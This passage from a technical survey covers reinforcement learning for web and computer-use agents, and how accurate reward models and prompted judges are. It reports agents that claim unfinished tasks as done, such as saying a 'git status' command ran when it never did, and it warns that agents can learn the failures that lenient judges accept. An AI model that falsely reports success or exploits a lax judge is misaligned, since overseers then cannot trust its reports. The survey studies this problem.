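where $r$ is the verdict, $V$ is the critic's estimate and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. After a failure, $r = 0$ and only the change in the critic's estimate remains.

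Suppose that opening the orders page raised the estimate from 0.4 to 0.6, an advantage of 0.2. With a limit of ten steps, the cut-off is 0.1, so the agent imitates this action even though the attempt failed. The premature stop falls below the cut-off and has no effect. DigiRL can thus learn from good actions in failed attempts, but it doesn't directly make bad actions less likely.

DigiRL also has a value function that scores whole instructions, which it uses to choose the tasks that offer the most to learn. Bai and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on up to 64 Android emulators at once, with rewards from a prompted judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro. In results from June 2024, the agent's success rate on Android in the Wild tasks rose from 17.7% after imitation of human demonstrations to 67.2%, compared with 57.8% for filtered behaviour cloning.

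### WebRL, phase by phase

DigiRL chooses among existing tasks, while WebRL creates new ones. Qi and colleagues first trained an agent on the WebArena-Lite demonstrations and ran it on the training tasks, whose checkers identified the failures. The instructions it had failed formed the initial failure set. Each of the eight phases then went as follows:

1. GPT-4o writes new instructions, with instructions from the failure set as examples.
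2. The critic scores each new instruction at its starting page. WebRL keeps those with scores between 0.05 and 0.75, which excludes tasks that look hopeless or too easy for the current agent.
3. GPT-4o removes tasks that the websites don't support. The researchers had reviewed generated tasks by hand and turned their findings into a prompt for this step. Generation and filtering continue until 500 tasks remain.
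4. The agent attempts the tasks, and the reward model judges the attempts.
5. The agent and the critic train on all the new attempts, successful or not, and on selected actions from earlier successes.
6. The successful trajectories go into a replay buffer, a store of past attempts, and the failed instructions join the failure set.

GPT-4o is prompted to write tasks of similar difficulty to the examples. Harder tasks emerge because the examples are tasks the agent has failed, and because the critic's scores for easy tasks rise above 0.75 as the agent improves. Some new tasks are easier versions of old ones. One early instruction was to find quantities in a best-sellers report "for the year". A version in the next phase specified a "yearly interval", and this clearer wording allowed the agent to succeed.

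In this loop, each verdict affects the updates to the agent and the critic, determines whether the attempt enters the replay buffer, and influences which tasks GPT-4o writes next.

### From a verdict to an advantage

The critic starts as a copy of the imitation-trained agent and learns from the reward model's verdicts, with the cross-entropy loss given earlier. WebRL combines the critic's estimates with the verdict to calculate the advantage of each action:

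$$A_t = \lambda\big(r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big) + (1-\lambda)\big(r - V(s_t)\big).$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, which is 0 before the last step, and $r$ is the final verdict. The first term uses the critic to measure whether the action improved the agent's chances of success. The second compares the outcome with the critic's prediction. Relying on the critic makes the estimate steadier but carries over the critic's errors, while the outcome depends heavily on what happened later in the attempt. Qi and colleagues weight the two terms equally, with $\lambda = 0.5$.

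Take again the click that raised the critic's estimate from 0.4 to 0.6. If the verdict is 1, the advantage is

$$0.5 \times (0.6 - 0.4) + 0.5 \times (1 - 0.4) = +0.4.$$

If the verdict is 0, it is

$$0.5 \times (0.6 - 0.4) + 0.5 \times (0 - 0.4) = -0.1.$$

A single wrong verdict reverses the direction of the update. A false negative, where a successful run is judged a failure, makes the agent less likely to repeat a good click. A false positive rewards the good click, but also the later mistake that made the run fail.

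In general, changing the verdict shifts the advantage of every action before the last by 0.5. An action in a failed attempt has a positive advantage only if

$$V(s_{t+1}) > 2V(s_t),$$

that is, if it more than doubles the critic's estimate. WebRL therefore recovers fewer good actions from failures than DigiRL does. With the same numbers, DigiRL imitated the click and WebRL discourages it.

The experiments also used a discount factor of 0.9, which multiplies $V(s_{t+1})$ by 0.9 and shrinks the final reward by a further 10% for every step that remains. In the example, the click's advantage is now +0.23 if it came three steps before the end of a successful attempt, +0.04 if it came ten steps before, and −0.13 if the attempt failed. The critic's loss has no discount, so it still estimates the plain chance of success. As a result, an action ten steps before the end of a successful attempt can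 get a negative advantage. For example, if the action raised the estimate from 0.80 to 0.85, its advantage is −0.24. This encourages short solutions but can discourage correct early steps in long ones.

### The policy loss

WebRL's training objective rewards success and penalises the agent for drifting away from its version at the end of the previous phase, written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The penalty is based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For this objective, the best policy satisfies

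$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t, I)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t, I)} = A(s_t, a_t, I).$$

The loss is the squared gap between the two sides:

$$L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t, I)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t, I)} - A(s_t, a_t, I)\right)^2\right].$$

The loss gives each action a target probability of $\pi_{\text{ref}} \, e^{A/\beta}$. Suppose the old agent chose the click half the time, and let $\beta = 1$. An advantage of +0.4 sets the target at $0.5 \times 1.49 = 0.75$, and an advantage of −0.1 sets it at $0.5 \times 0.90 = 0.45$. Unlike AWR, WebRL makes an action less probable when its advantage is negative, and it stops adjusting the probability once it reaches the target.

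With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the same +0.4 would call for a 55-fold increase in probability. This is impossible for an action that already has a probability of one half, so the update would push its probability towards 1. In one-phase tests by Qi and colleagues, a very small $\beta$ of 0.01 made the agent overfit and score worse. Values of 1 or more limited the agent's improvement when there was no replay buffer, but larger values did not hurt performance when the buffer was used.

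Qi and colleagues also tried a loss with exponential weights, like AWR's, and found that the squared loss worked better. But only the squared-loss version trained on the replay buffer, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

### Replaying old successes

An agent that trains only on new tasks can forget how to do earlier ones. To prevent this, WebRL mixes in up to twice as much old data as new. It selects the old data by perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that the agent gives to an action's tokens. It keeps actions with a perplexity between 1/0.95 and 1/0.5, which means a mean token probability between 0.5 and 0.95. This excludes actions the agent has mastered and those that are still very unfamiliar.

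In the first phase, this filter produced a success rate of 31.5%, compared with 29.1% for the whole buffer. The difference is only four tasks (52 against 48), so the benefit is uncertain. Using only the unfamiliar actions did clearly worse, at 23.0%.

The buffer holds no failed attempts. When Qi and colleagues added them, the agent improved more slowly and less steadily. They attribute this to the problem in the example above, that good actions in failed attempts often get a negative advantage, and replaying the attempts repeats the mistake. WebRL therefore uses a failed trajectory in only one phase, although its instruction can still be used to generate new tasks.

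A buffer of successes may also make the critic too optimistic, because the critic trains on the same mixture. If the agent succeeds on 40% of its new attempts and the old data reaches its limit, successes make up

$$\frac{0.4 + 2}{3} = 80\%$$

of the mixture. Unless the critic can tell old situations from new ones, its estimates will drift towards 80%. This would lower the advantages and cause WebRL to reject some suitable tasks as too easy.

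### WebRL's results

Qi and colleagues published their first results in late 2024 and the version cited here in January 2025. All the agents attempted the 165 WebArena-Lite test tasks, and the benchmark's checkers, not the reward model, scored their attempts.

| Training | Practice after imitation | Llama 3.1 8B | GLM-4 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4.8% | 6.1% |
| Imitation of demonstrations | None | 20.6% | 22.4% |
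| Filtered behaviour cloning | Stored attempts from WebRL's first phase | 23.0% | 24.8% |
| AWR | Stored attempts from WebRL's first phase | 28.5% | 27.9% |
| DigiRL | Eight rounds on the first phase's tasks | 30.3% | 31.5% |
| WebRL | Eight phases with new tasks in each | 42.4% | 43.0% |

A Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 23.0% after imitation learning and 49.1% after training with WebRL. The prompted GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o of the time scored 17.6% and 13.9%.

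With the smaller Llama model, WebRL completed 20 more tasks than DigiRL, a gap that chance would not easily explain. Four WebRL runs with different random seeds all finished above the comparison methods, and two alternative prompts for generating tasks gave success rates of 40.6% and 43.6%. WebRL's agent got stuck in loops less often than the imitation-trained agents and did better on long tasks. But its success rate on the map site rose at first and then fell, possibly because the training had shifted towards shopping and shop administration.

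The table does not compare the losses on equal terms, because only DigiRL had as many rounds as WebRL, and DigiRL was trained on 500 tasks instead of 4,000.

### The curriculum's share of the gain

After imitation, training with WebRL raised the smaller Llama agent's score by 21.8 points. Qi and colleagues removed parts of WebRL to find the source of the gain. When the agent practised on the first phase's tasks throughout, it finished 8 to 10 points lower, at 33% to 35%. Removing the KL constraint lowered the score by about as much. Without the replay buffer, the agent reached only about 25%. With neither the buffer nor the constraint, it ended at 20%, slightly below its level after imitation.

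The generated curriculum therefore accounts for roughly 8 to 10 points of the gain, and adding it to DigiRL improved that method too. The other 12 to 14 points came from practice on a fixed set of 500 tasks. These shares aren't exact, because the parts depend on each other. Removing the buffer lowered performance more than removing the curriculum did, and a curriculum helps little if the agent forgets what it learned in each phase during the next.

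Neither the fixed tasks nor the new ones had checkers, so WebRL needed another source of verdicts for all its gains after imitation. But WebRL didn't test a worse judge or a perfect one in place of its reward model, so the results can't show how much the model's accuracy mattered. Some of the stability may have come instead from the WebArena-Lite demonstrations that started the replay buffer, whose success doesn't depend on the reward model.

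Someone could measure how much the reward model's wrong verdicts lower the agent's final success rate by running WebRL's algorithm on tasks that have checkers, once with the checkers' verdicts and once with the reward model's. A third run with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge would show whether the trained reward model's lead of about eight points in accuracy produces a better agent.

### Groups of attempts at the same task

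Qi and colleagues chose an off-policy method, which can learn from attempts by earlier versions of the agent, because interacting with websites is slow and expensive. Many later projects use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) instead. The agent attempts the same task $G$ times, and the algorithm compares the attempts, so it needs no critic. The advantage $A_i$ of an attempt is its reward minus the mean reward of the $G$ attempts, divided by their standard deviation. VeriCUA's training uses the same formula, but takes the mean and standard deviation from a batch of attempts at different tasks.

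If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and none of the attempts has any effect. A single false positive in such a group gets +2.65, more than either real success in the first group.

In the multi-turn version, every action in an attempt has the attempt's advantage. As *OpenWebRL* writes it, the loss is

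$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t}\frac{1}{|y_{i,t}|}\sum_{k}\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big),$$

where $T_i$ is the number of turns in attempt $i$ and $y_{i,t}$ is the agent's output at turn $t$, with $k$ counting its tokens. The ratio $\rho$ is a token's probability under the current agent divided by its probability when the agent made the attempt. Clipping limits how far one batch can move the agent. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the incentive to make an action in a success more probable disappears after a 20% increase.

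In the failed search for cancelled orders, GRPO lowers the probability of the three correct actions along with that of the premature stop. Comparison within the group compensates for this, because the advantages in a group add up to zero. If all eight attempts were equally long and began by opening the sales menu, the pushes on that action would largely cancel out. Most of the training signal therefore goes to the actions that differ between successes and failures. Because GRPO divides by $T_i$, each action in a twenty-step failure gets half the push of an action in a ten-step failure, which weakens the penalty for long, aimless attempts.

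### WebAgent-R1: checkers without a reward model

Wei and colleagues trained WebAgent-R1 in 2025 using multi-turn GRPO. They started from the same Llama model as WebRL and trained it first by imitation, then with GRPO on the 647 WebArena tasks that are not in the WebArena-Lite test set. These tasks have checkers, so the researchers needed no outcome reward model, and they generated no new tasks. To save memory, they replaced each earlier page in the agent's input with a short placeholder but kept all the agent's earlier actions.

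WebAgent-R1 completed 74 of the test tasks (44.8%), compared with WebRL's 70. Each score has a standard error of nearly 4 points, so this is effectively a tie. The untrained model scored 8.5% in the WebAgent-R1 paper and 4.8% in the WebRL paper because Wei and colleagues prompted it to think before acting. Without that prompt, they also measured 4.8%.

With a simpler algorithm, 647 tasks with checkers can do about as well as 4,000 generated tasks with a reward model, so a team that already has the checkers has little reason to train an ORM for the same websites. The tie doesn't show that accurate rewards are unimportant, since the two projects also differ in their algorithms and tasks. WebAgent-R1's practice tasks may have been closer to the test, because WebArena's tasks come from shared templates and many of the 647 could be variants of test tasks. WebRL's new tasks were derived from VisualAgentBench's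 separate training set.

According to *WEBSERV* (2025), WebAgent-R1's parallel attempts share one web server, which can cause interference and unstable training. If one attempt deletes a product that another must find, the second can fail even if the agent made no mistake. Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, name poor reproducibility as one of the main obstacles in such training, which is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from a gap of four tasks.

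Wei and colleagues also tested training the agent without demonstrations. When reinforcement learning followed imitation, the success rate of a Qwen model with three billion parameters rose from 20.0% to 33.9%. Without imitation, it started at 6.1% and ended slightly lower. That model often produced incomplete actions and rarely succeeded, so most of its groups of attempts would have contained only failures, which gave it nothing to learn from even if every verdict was correct.

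### Model verdicts in group methods

GRPO works the same way with verdicts from a model. *OpenWebRL* (June 2026) gives a positive reward if a judge accepts the attempt and the agent's output has the right format. Repeated format errors earn a negative reward, and everything else earns zero. In the paper's overview of multi-turn training methods, WebRL is the only one whose reward comes solely from a trained judge. The others that use reinforcement learning rely on rules, prompted judges or a mixture.

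*OpAgent*, published by Ant Group in early 2026, adds a score for each step. Its outcome judge, based on WebJudge, rates the screenshots of an attempt for task completion, accuracy of the actions and efficiency. Completion scores run up to 5, and a score of −1 marks obstacles such as login walls. OpAgent drops those attempts so that the agent isn't penalised for them. For single steps, a set of rules looks for useless actions:

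- An action that the browser can't execute gets a small penalty, such as −0.001.
- An action that changes the address or hits a working button or link gets 0.
- Any other action gets the penalty if the screen stays exactly the same.
- If the screen did change, a vision-language model decides whether the change was progress.

The step score can only subtract, so it discourages wasted clicks but doesn't reward good ones. GRPO may magnify these penalties, even though they are tiny beside the five-point scale. If OpAgent adds them to the outcome score before comparing a group, attempts with equal outcome scores will differ by a few thousandths. Dividing by an equally small standard deviation turns these differences into advantages of normal size, so the agent learns something even from a group of failures. The published comparisons don't include a version without the step penalties, so the benefit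 of the penalties is unknown.

With these rewards, the share of WebArena tasks that Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking solved at least once in five attempts rose from 27.4% to 38.1%. Its single-attempt rate rose by 8.1 points. The agent had practised on the test instructions, but without access to the answers. Its score rose from 8.2% to 42.3% on the map site, but by only 3.5 points on the shop administration site. These figures aren't comparable with WebRL's 42.4%, which comes from one attempt at each of 165 tasks that its agent hadn't practised on.

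*DynaWeb* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also replaces the website with a language model, trained on recorded transitions between pages, that predicts how a page changes after each action. The agent practises on these predicted pages, and a model assesses whether it completed the task. Training also includes real expert trajectories to keep it stable. The algorithm is related to GRPO but calculates one probability ratio per attempt rather than one per token.

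Ding and colleagues report consistent gains on WebArena and WebVoyager. A checker could not supply the reward here because a predicted page has no database behind it. If the prediction wrongly shows that an order went through, even a correct reading of the page leads to a false success.

### WebArena scores in 2026

The highest scores on WebArena come from systems that combine several models. In the ranking that *OpAgent* published for January 2026, its full system came first with 71.6%, followed by ColorBrowserAgent, which uses GPT-5, with 71.2%. OpenAI's Operator scored 58.1%. OpAgent's 71.6% does not come from reinforcement learning from verdicts. Gemini 3 Pro plans, checks progress and writes the answers, using tips that people wrote for each site, and the model that locates buttons on the screen is a version trained only on examples.

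A small trained agent can outscore a strong general model on these tasks. In the 2026 audit by Gan and colleagues, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 36% of its attempts at the WebArena-Lite tasks, even counting successes the checkers had rejected. WebRL's eight-billion-parameter agent, trained on demonstrations from the same sites, had reached 42.4% by January 2025.

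## How accurate are trained models and prompted judges?

Published accuracy figures for prompted judges and trained reward models mostly fall between 70% and 90%, but they are hard to interpret without the agent's success rate. *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested prompted judges on a GPT-4 agent's attempts at WebArena's 812 tasks. The best judge agreed with the benchmark's checkers on 82.1% of the attempts. But the agent had completed only about 15% of the tasks, so a judge that always answered "failure" would have scored about 85%.

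Write $TP$ for the successes that a judge accepts, $FP$ for the failures it accepts and $FN$ for the successes it rejects. The judge makes $FP + FN$ errors, and the constant answer "failure" makes $TP + FN$. The judge is therefore less accurate than the constant answer exactly when

$$FP > TP,$$

which means that most of the attempts it accepts are failures. At the 14.4% success rate reported for this agent, there were 117 successes, and the best judge made 145 errors. Its precision was then at most 117/262, or 45%, and still about 40% if it recognised only half of the successes. That is poor, but it is also about three times the share of successes among all attempts, so the judge was informative even though a constant answer was more accurate.

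Pan and colleagues tried two designs that WebRL later included in its comparison of judges. In the end-to-end design, a vision-language model such as GPT-4V judges directly from the last screenshot. In the other, a language model judges from a caption of that screenshot. Both judges also receive the user's instruction and the agent's actions. Open captioning models left out too much detail, so the team fine-tuned one on 1,263 screenshots with descriptions written by GPT-4V and checked by people. They did not give the captioning model the user's instruction, because when it had the instruction it tended to describe things the task called for that were not on the screen.

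| Judge | WebArena, agreement with checkers | Android, agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, end to end | 80.6% | 90.6% |
| Captioner and GPT-4 | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Captioner and Mixtral (an open model) | 74.4% | 92.9% |
| Qwen-VL-chat (an open model), end to end | 68.0% | 70.2% |

The Android column covers 120 tasks, each attempted by three agents and a human demonstrator. One of the agents almost never succeeded, which probably made many of the attempts easy to judge.

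### Four later test sets

Researchers have since built larger or more varied sets for testing judges. *AgentRewardBench* has 1,302 attempts by four agents at 351 web tasks from five benchmarks, including WebArena. Six experts labelled the attempts, and a second annotator agreed with 89.3% of the labels in the subset the team checked. The published scores cover 1,106 of these attempts.

*CUARewardBench* (2025), from Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team, contains 272 attempts by seven agents at OSWorld's desktop tasks. People labelled the attempts and counted an attempt as a failure if it left harmful side effects. The team left out tasks that either no agent or nearly every agent had solved, as well as attempts of 25 steps or more.

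*OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced OGRBench, which has 1,409 attempts by eight agents on Ubuntu, Windows, macOS, Android and the web. Its labels come from the checkers of existing benchmarks. For OSReward, published in July 2026, Qiushi Sun and colleagues wrote new tasks for the web, phones, Windows and Ubuntu and had people label the attempts. A correct answer counts as a failure if the agent guessed it or already knew it instead of finding it in the environment. OSReward has 1,019 attempts, including a hard subset of 284, mostly ones on which the annotators had disagreed.

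| Test set | Labels | Share of successes | Best constant answer | Most accurate single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena attempts, Pan and colleagues | Checkers | About 15% | About 85% | 82.1% |
| *AgentRewardBench* | Experts | 27% | 73% | 86% |
| *CUARewardBench* | People | 51% | 51% | 82.0% |
| OGRBench | Checkers | 50% | 50% | 90.8% |
| OSReward | People | 43% | 57% | 89.7% |
| OSReward, hard subset | People | 30% | 70% | 69.7% |

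*AgentRewardBench* reports precision and recall instead of accuracy, but its figures imply 295 successes, which lets us calculate the accuracy. A judge's accuracy is more informative when compared with the accuracy of always giving the same answer. Even so, judges in different rows can't be ranked against each other, because the agents, tasks and labels all differ.

### Checkers and judges err in opposite directions

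None of the 12 judges in *AgentRewardBench* reached 70% precision. The benchmarks' own checkers had higher precision but much lower recall. The last two columns below are calculated from the first two.

| Evaluator | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' checkers | 83.8% | 55.9% | 4% | 85% |
| GPT-4o with the last accessibility tree | 69.8% | 83.1% | 13% | 86% |
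| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the last screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% | 12% | 85% |
| Pan and colleagues' captioner design, with GPT-4o | 67.7% | 71.9% | 12% | 83% |
| NNetNav's judge, with Llama 3.3 | 52.5% | 82.4% | 27% | 75% |

NNetNav's judge reads a summary of how the pages changed, rates the attempt from 1 to 5 and accepts it at 4 or above.

The checkers and the GPT-4o judge have almost the same accuracy, but they make different errors. The checkers rejected 130 successes and accepted 32 failures, while the judge rejected about 50 successes and accepted about 106 failures. The checkers therefore understate the agents' success rates. On WebArena, the GPT-4o agent's success rate was 42.3% according to the experts, 25.6% according to the checkers and 50.0% according to the GPT-4o judge. The checkers also ranked the Qwen2.5-VL agent above the GPT-4o agent, the reverse of the experts' ranking.

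The Universal Verifier's team rechecked some of the experts' labels more strictly, and the results suggest that the experts may have been somewhat generous. If so, the checkers missed fewer real successes than the table indicates.

*AgentRewardBench* also shows how much the 2024 WebArena result depended on the test conditions. The captioner design with GPT-4o had an accuracy of 79% on the new set's WebArena attempts, 38% of which succeeded. This is lower than the original 82.1%, but it is 17 points above the accuracy of always answering "failure", whereas the design was 3 points below that baseline in the 2024 test. The later test had a stronger judge model, more successful agents and expert labels, and the results don't show how much each of these contributed. WebArena's own checkers agreed with the experts on only 77% of the new set's WebArena attempts.

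Accuracy measured against checkers, as on OGRBench, therefore partly reflects how well a judge reproduces the checkers' mistakes, and a judge that was always right would score below 100%.

### The same model as a strict and a lenient judge

A judge's accuracy can depend more on its set-up than on the underlying model. When Li and colleagues used GPT-5-mini with ZeroGUI's judging method on OGRBench, it recognised 2.9% of the successes. On OSReward, it recognised 93.8%. The larger GPT-5 recognised 59.9% on OGRBench and 86.8% on OSReward. ZeroGUI's method gave the models only the last two screenshots, while OSReward's judges get the last five along with the agent's actions and reasoning. GPT-5-mini seems to reject nearly everything it can't confirm. The Qwen models in the same test usually accepted attempts when the evidence was unclear, and recognised 60% to 75% of successes. The attempts and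 labels also differ between the two benchmarks, but these differences can hardly explain a gap of 91 points.

Differences in set-up also decide which judging method looks best. OS-Themis splits the work among four roles, each played by a prompted model:

1. A selector picks the steps that had to succeed, such as reaching the camera preview and then taking the photo.
2. A verifier checks each of these milestones against the screenshots from just before and after the step.
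3. A reviewer looks for missing milestones and lenient criteria, and sends them back for revision.
4. A judge reads the whole exchange and gives the verdict. Repeated revisions or borderline results make it more cautious.

Li and colleagues report that OS-Themis was on average 7.7 points more accurate than ZeroGUI's method. In the later comparison by Xiong and colleagues on the same attempts, ZeroGUI's method was more accurate. They gave it ten screenshots instead of two, which raised its accuracy with Gemini 3 Flash from 78.1% to 87.7%. They also limited OS-Themis to ten, although its selector is designed to search the whole attempt. ZeroGUI's method therefore had too little evidence in the first comparison, and OS-Themis may have had too little in the second. The two papers also used different sets of models, so neither shows which method is better.

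### Accepting unfinished work

Qiushi Sun and colleagues tested 27 general models on OSReward with the same prompt and inputs, so these scores can be compared directly. The table shows some of these models, plus the team's own trained model, OS-Shepherd-9B, and the Qwen model it was trained from. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge labels correctly, so a judge that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The last column is calculated from the two accuracy columns.

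| Judge | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy, all | Accuracy, hard subset | Balanced accuracy, hard subset | Accuracy, other 735 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 11.1% | 89.7% | 69.7% | 69.7% | 97% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.8% | 12.2% | 89.5% | 67.3% | 67.0% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6% | 20.2% | 87.0% | 57.0% | 65.2% | 99% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.6% | 14.0% | 86.1% | 60.2% | 61.9% | 96% |
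| GPT-5.2 | 73.0% | 7.8% | 83.9% | 63.0% | 53.8% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 31.0% | 81.0% | 39.4% | 53.9% | 97% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.9% | 40.1% | 76.7% | 39.4% | 55.9% | 91% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 53.7% | 69.4% | 31.1% | 50.2% | 84% |

Most of the judges are lenient. Across all 27, false positives outnumber false negatives by three to one, and two thirds of all errors come from accepting an incomplete task as complete. One task required the agent to run the command `git status`. The agent reported that it had finished, and judges accepted this report, although the command never appeared in the terminal. In a similar case in *AgentRewardBench*, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put it in the shopping cart and stopped, but the GPT-4o judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

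Qiushi Sun and colleagues say that every judge's most common error is accepting failures, which makes up at least 48% of its mistakes. This is not true of GPT-5.2, which by their own figures rejected about 119 successes and accepted about 45 failures. GPT-5.2 was similarly strict in the tests of the Universal Verifier.

The judges seem to be lenient because they rely on the agent's text. When the researchers removed the text of the actions and reasoning, accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average and 22.7% of the verdicts changed. Choosing different screenshots moved accuracy by less than half a point and changed 5% to 7% of verdicts, about as many as rerunning the same judge with some randomness. Likewise, in *AgentRewardBench*, GPT-4o mini had 60.7% precision and 73.9% recall when it saw only the agent's actions and reasoning, and 61.5% precision and 86.1% recall when it also saw the page's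 accessibility tree.

Cui and colleagues did find that earlier screenshots help, but their single-screenshot judges didn't receive the agent's reasoning, which often describes what was on the earlier screens. A warning in the prompt isn't enough to correct this reliance on text, since OSReward's prompt already tells judges that the agent may wrongly claim success.

On the hard subset, every judge loses at least 20 points. The best one, Claude Opus 4.8, scores 69.7%, exactly what a judge that always answered "failure" would score. Accuracy averages 52% across the 27 judges, partly because 70% of the hard attempts are failures, which lowers lenient judges' scores sharply. Balanced accuracy averages about 60%, which is still weak, but only the most lenient judges, such as Qwen3-VL-30B, are at the level of chance.

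The better judges score about the same on the other 735 attempts. GPT-4o does as well on them as Claude Opus 4.8, and nearly all of the nine-point gap between the two on the full set comes from the hard attempts. The researchers chose the hard subset partly because judges tend to fail on it, which exaggerates the contrast. Even so, a judge's overall accuracy depends heavily on how many near-misses the test contains.

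Judges also have difficulty with long attempts. On OSWorld, a group of eight judges agreed with the checkers 76% of the time on shorter attempts but only 57% of the time on those longer than 16 steps. Their false positive rate rose from 20% to 37%, though some of those false positives may be successes that the checkers missed.

### Unanimous verdicts

One way to handle unreliable judges is to use a verdict only when several of them agree. *CUARewardBench* runs GLM-4.5V with two different prompts and Qwen2.5-VL-32B with the stricter of the two. It labels an attempt only if all three verdicts agree.

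| Rule | Precision | Recall | Share of failure verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V alone, strict prompt | 82.9% | 77.0% | 77.6% |
| Majority of three | 81.6% | 86.3% | 84.8% |
| Two judges, with a split vote counted as failure | 90.1% | 59.0% | 68.5% |
| Three judges, unanimous or no label | 89.8% | 56.8% | 93.3% |

The unanimous rule leaves about 94 of the 272 attempts (35%) unlabelled. It is most useful if the agent also learns from failures, because its failure verdicts are much more reliable. Filtered behaviour cloning uses only the successes, and for those, two judges do as well as three. The team has not used the rule to train an agent. The unlabelled attempts are probably the hard ones, which an agent may most need to learn from.

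Qiushi Sun and colleagues found that for 99% of the OSReward attempts, at least one judge in their pool was right. They take this as a sign that the pool has useful information that a vote can't extract. But a judge that accepts everything and one that rejects everything would together reach 100% by this measure, so the figure is weak evidence when the pool includes very lenient and very strict judges.

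Having a single judge think more also helps little. It raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B by 2.8 points and that of Claude Opus 4.6 by only 0.4.

### Does training still pay?

In 2024, WebRL's trained reward model was eight to nine points more accurate than GPT-4-Turbo on the same attempts with the same input. Two of the later benchmarks each compare a small reward model with the model it was trained from, using the same attempts, and their results conflict on whether training helped.

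*CUARewardBench* tests the World State Model, which was trained on 860 attempts at Chrome tasks. Its precision was 70.0%, close to the 73.9% its developers measured on OSWorld, but it recognised only 28 of the 139 successes. Its accuracy was 54.8%, below the 59.6% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it was trained from. *CUARewardBench* attributes this to the narrow training data. That may partly explain the result, but the published figures imply that both models judged 21 of the 30 Chrome attempts correctly, so training made the World State Model stricter but no more accurate even on Chrome.

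The same paper concludes that general models judge better than specialised ones. Of the specialised models it compared, only the World State Model was trained as a reward model. The other two are versions of GUI-OWL, which are trained mainly to operate computers. The smaller version beat its general counterpart by 6 to 10 points, depending on the prompt. The larger one scored about 2 points lower than its counterpart, which is within the sampling error for 272 attempts. GLM-4.5V, a general model, was the most accurate judge, but it is more than three times the size of any specialised model in the test.

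Training on a far larger and more varied corpus did improve OS-Shepherd-9B, raising its balanced accuracy from 79.4% to 86.3% on all of OSReward and from 55.9% to 61.9% on the hard subset. The gain in failures caught carried over to OSWorld, AndroidWorld and WebArena, none of which had supplied training tasks. On WebArena, the untrained Qwen model, like the judges of 2024, was less accurate than always answering "failure", while OS-Shepherd was among the best judges tested. These two cases suggest that training can help a small model a great deal if the data are broad enough.

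It no longer puts a small model ahead of the strongest general ones. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are more than three points more accurate than OS-Shepherd on the full set and seven to ten points more accurate on the hard subset. The main argument for OS-Shepherd is its price:

| Judge | Cost of judging OSReward once | Balanced accuracy, all | Balanced accuracy, hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $86.04 | 90.0% | 69.7% |
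| GPT-5.5 | $45.44 | 89.8% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | $2.17 | 87.0% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $2.02 | 88.2% | 65.2% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | $1.36 | 86.3% | 61.9% |

By balanced accuracy, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini both beat OS-Shepherd on the hard subset. Qiushi Sun and colleagues write that OS-Shepherd leads every similarly priced judge there, which is true of plain accuracy, but they warn against using that measure on that subset. A training run that costs $68 with OS-Shepherd would cost about $100 with Gemini 3 Flash, so the saving is small.

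OS-Shepherd's clearer advantage over either of these cheap alternatives is that it accepts fewer failed attempts as successes. If an agent succeeds in 20% of its attempts, the OSReward figures imply a precision of 61% for OS-Shepherd and 54% for Gemini 3 Flash. Better criteria might close that gap without training. With AdaptRubric, Gemini 3 Flash had a false positive rate of about 7% on OGRBench, though those attempts may have been easier to judge. A team can also run OS-Shepherd on its own hardware and pay only for computing time.

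None of the four later benchmarks tested WebRL's trained reward model. Qiushi Sun and colleagues left out specialised reward models because each needs its own input format, and Xiong and colleagues ran WebRL's prompt on general models instead of the trained one. WebRL's score of 80.8% and Claude Opus 4.8's 89.7% were measured on different attempts, so the nine-point gap doesn't show how far general models have overtaken WebRL's.

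## What do wrong verdicts do to the agent trained on them?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to make the kind of attempts that its reward model accepts. The agent still learns the task, but more slowly, if the reward model's mistakes are spread evenly across everything the agent might do. But if the reward model tends to accept one kind of failure, the agent can learn to fail in that way.

### Errors that affect every attempt equally

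Let $p$ be the agent's true success rate, $a$ the reward model's false positive rate and $b$ its false negative rate. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds and the model recognises this, which has probability $p(1-b)$, or if it fails and the model accepts it anyway, which has probability $(1-p)a$. The expected reward is

$$p(1-b) + (1-p)a = a + (1-a-b)\,p.$$

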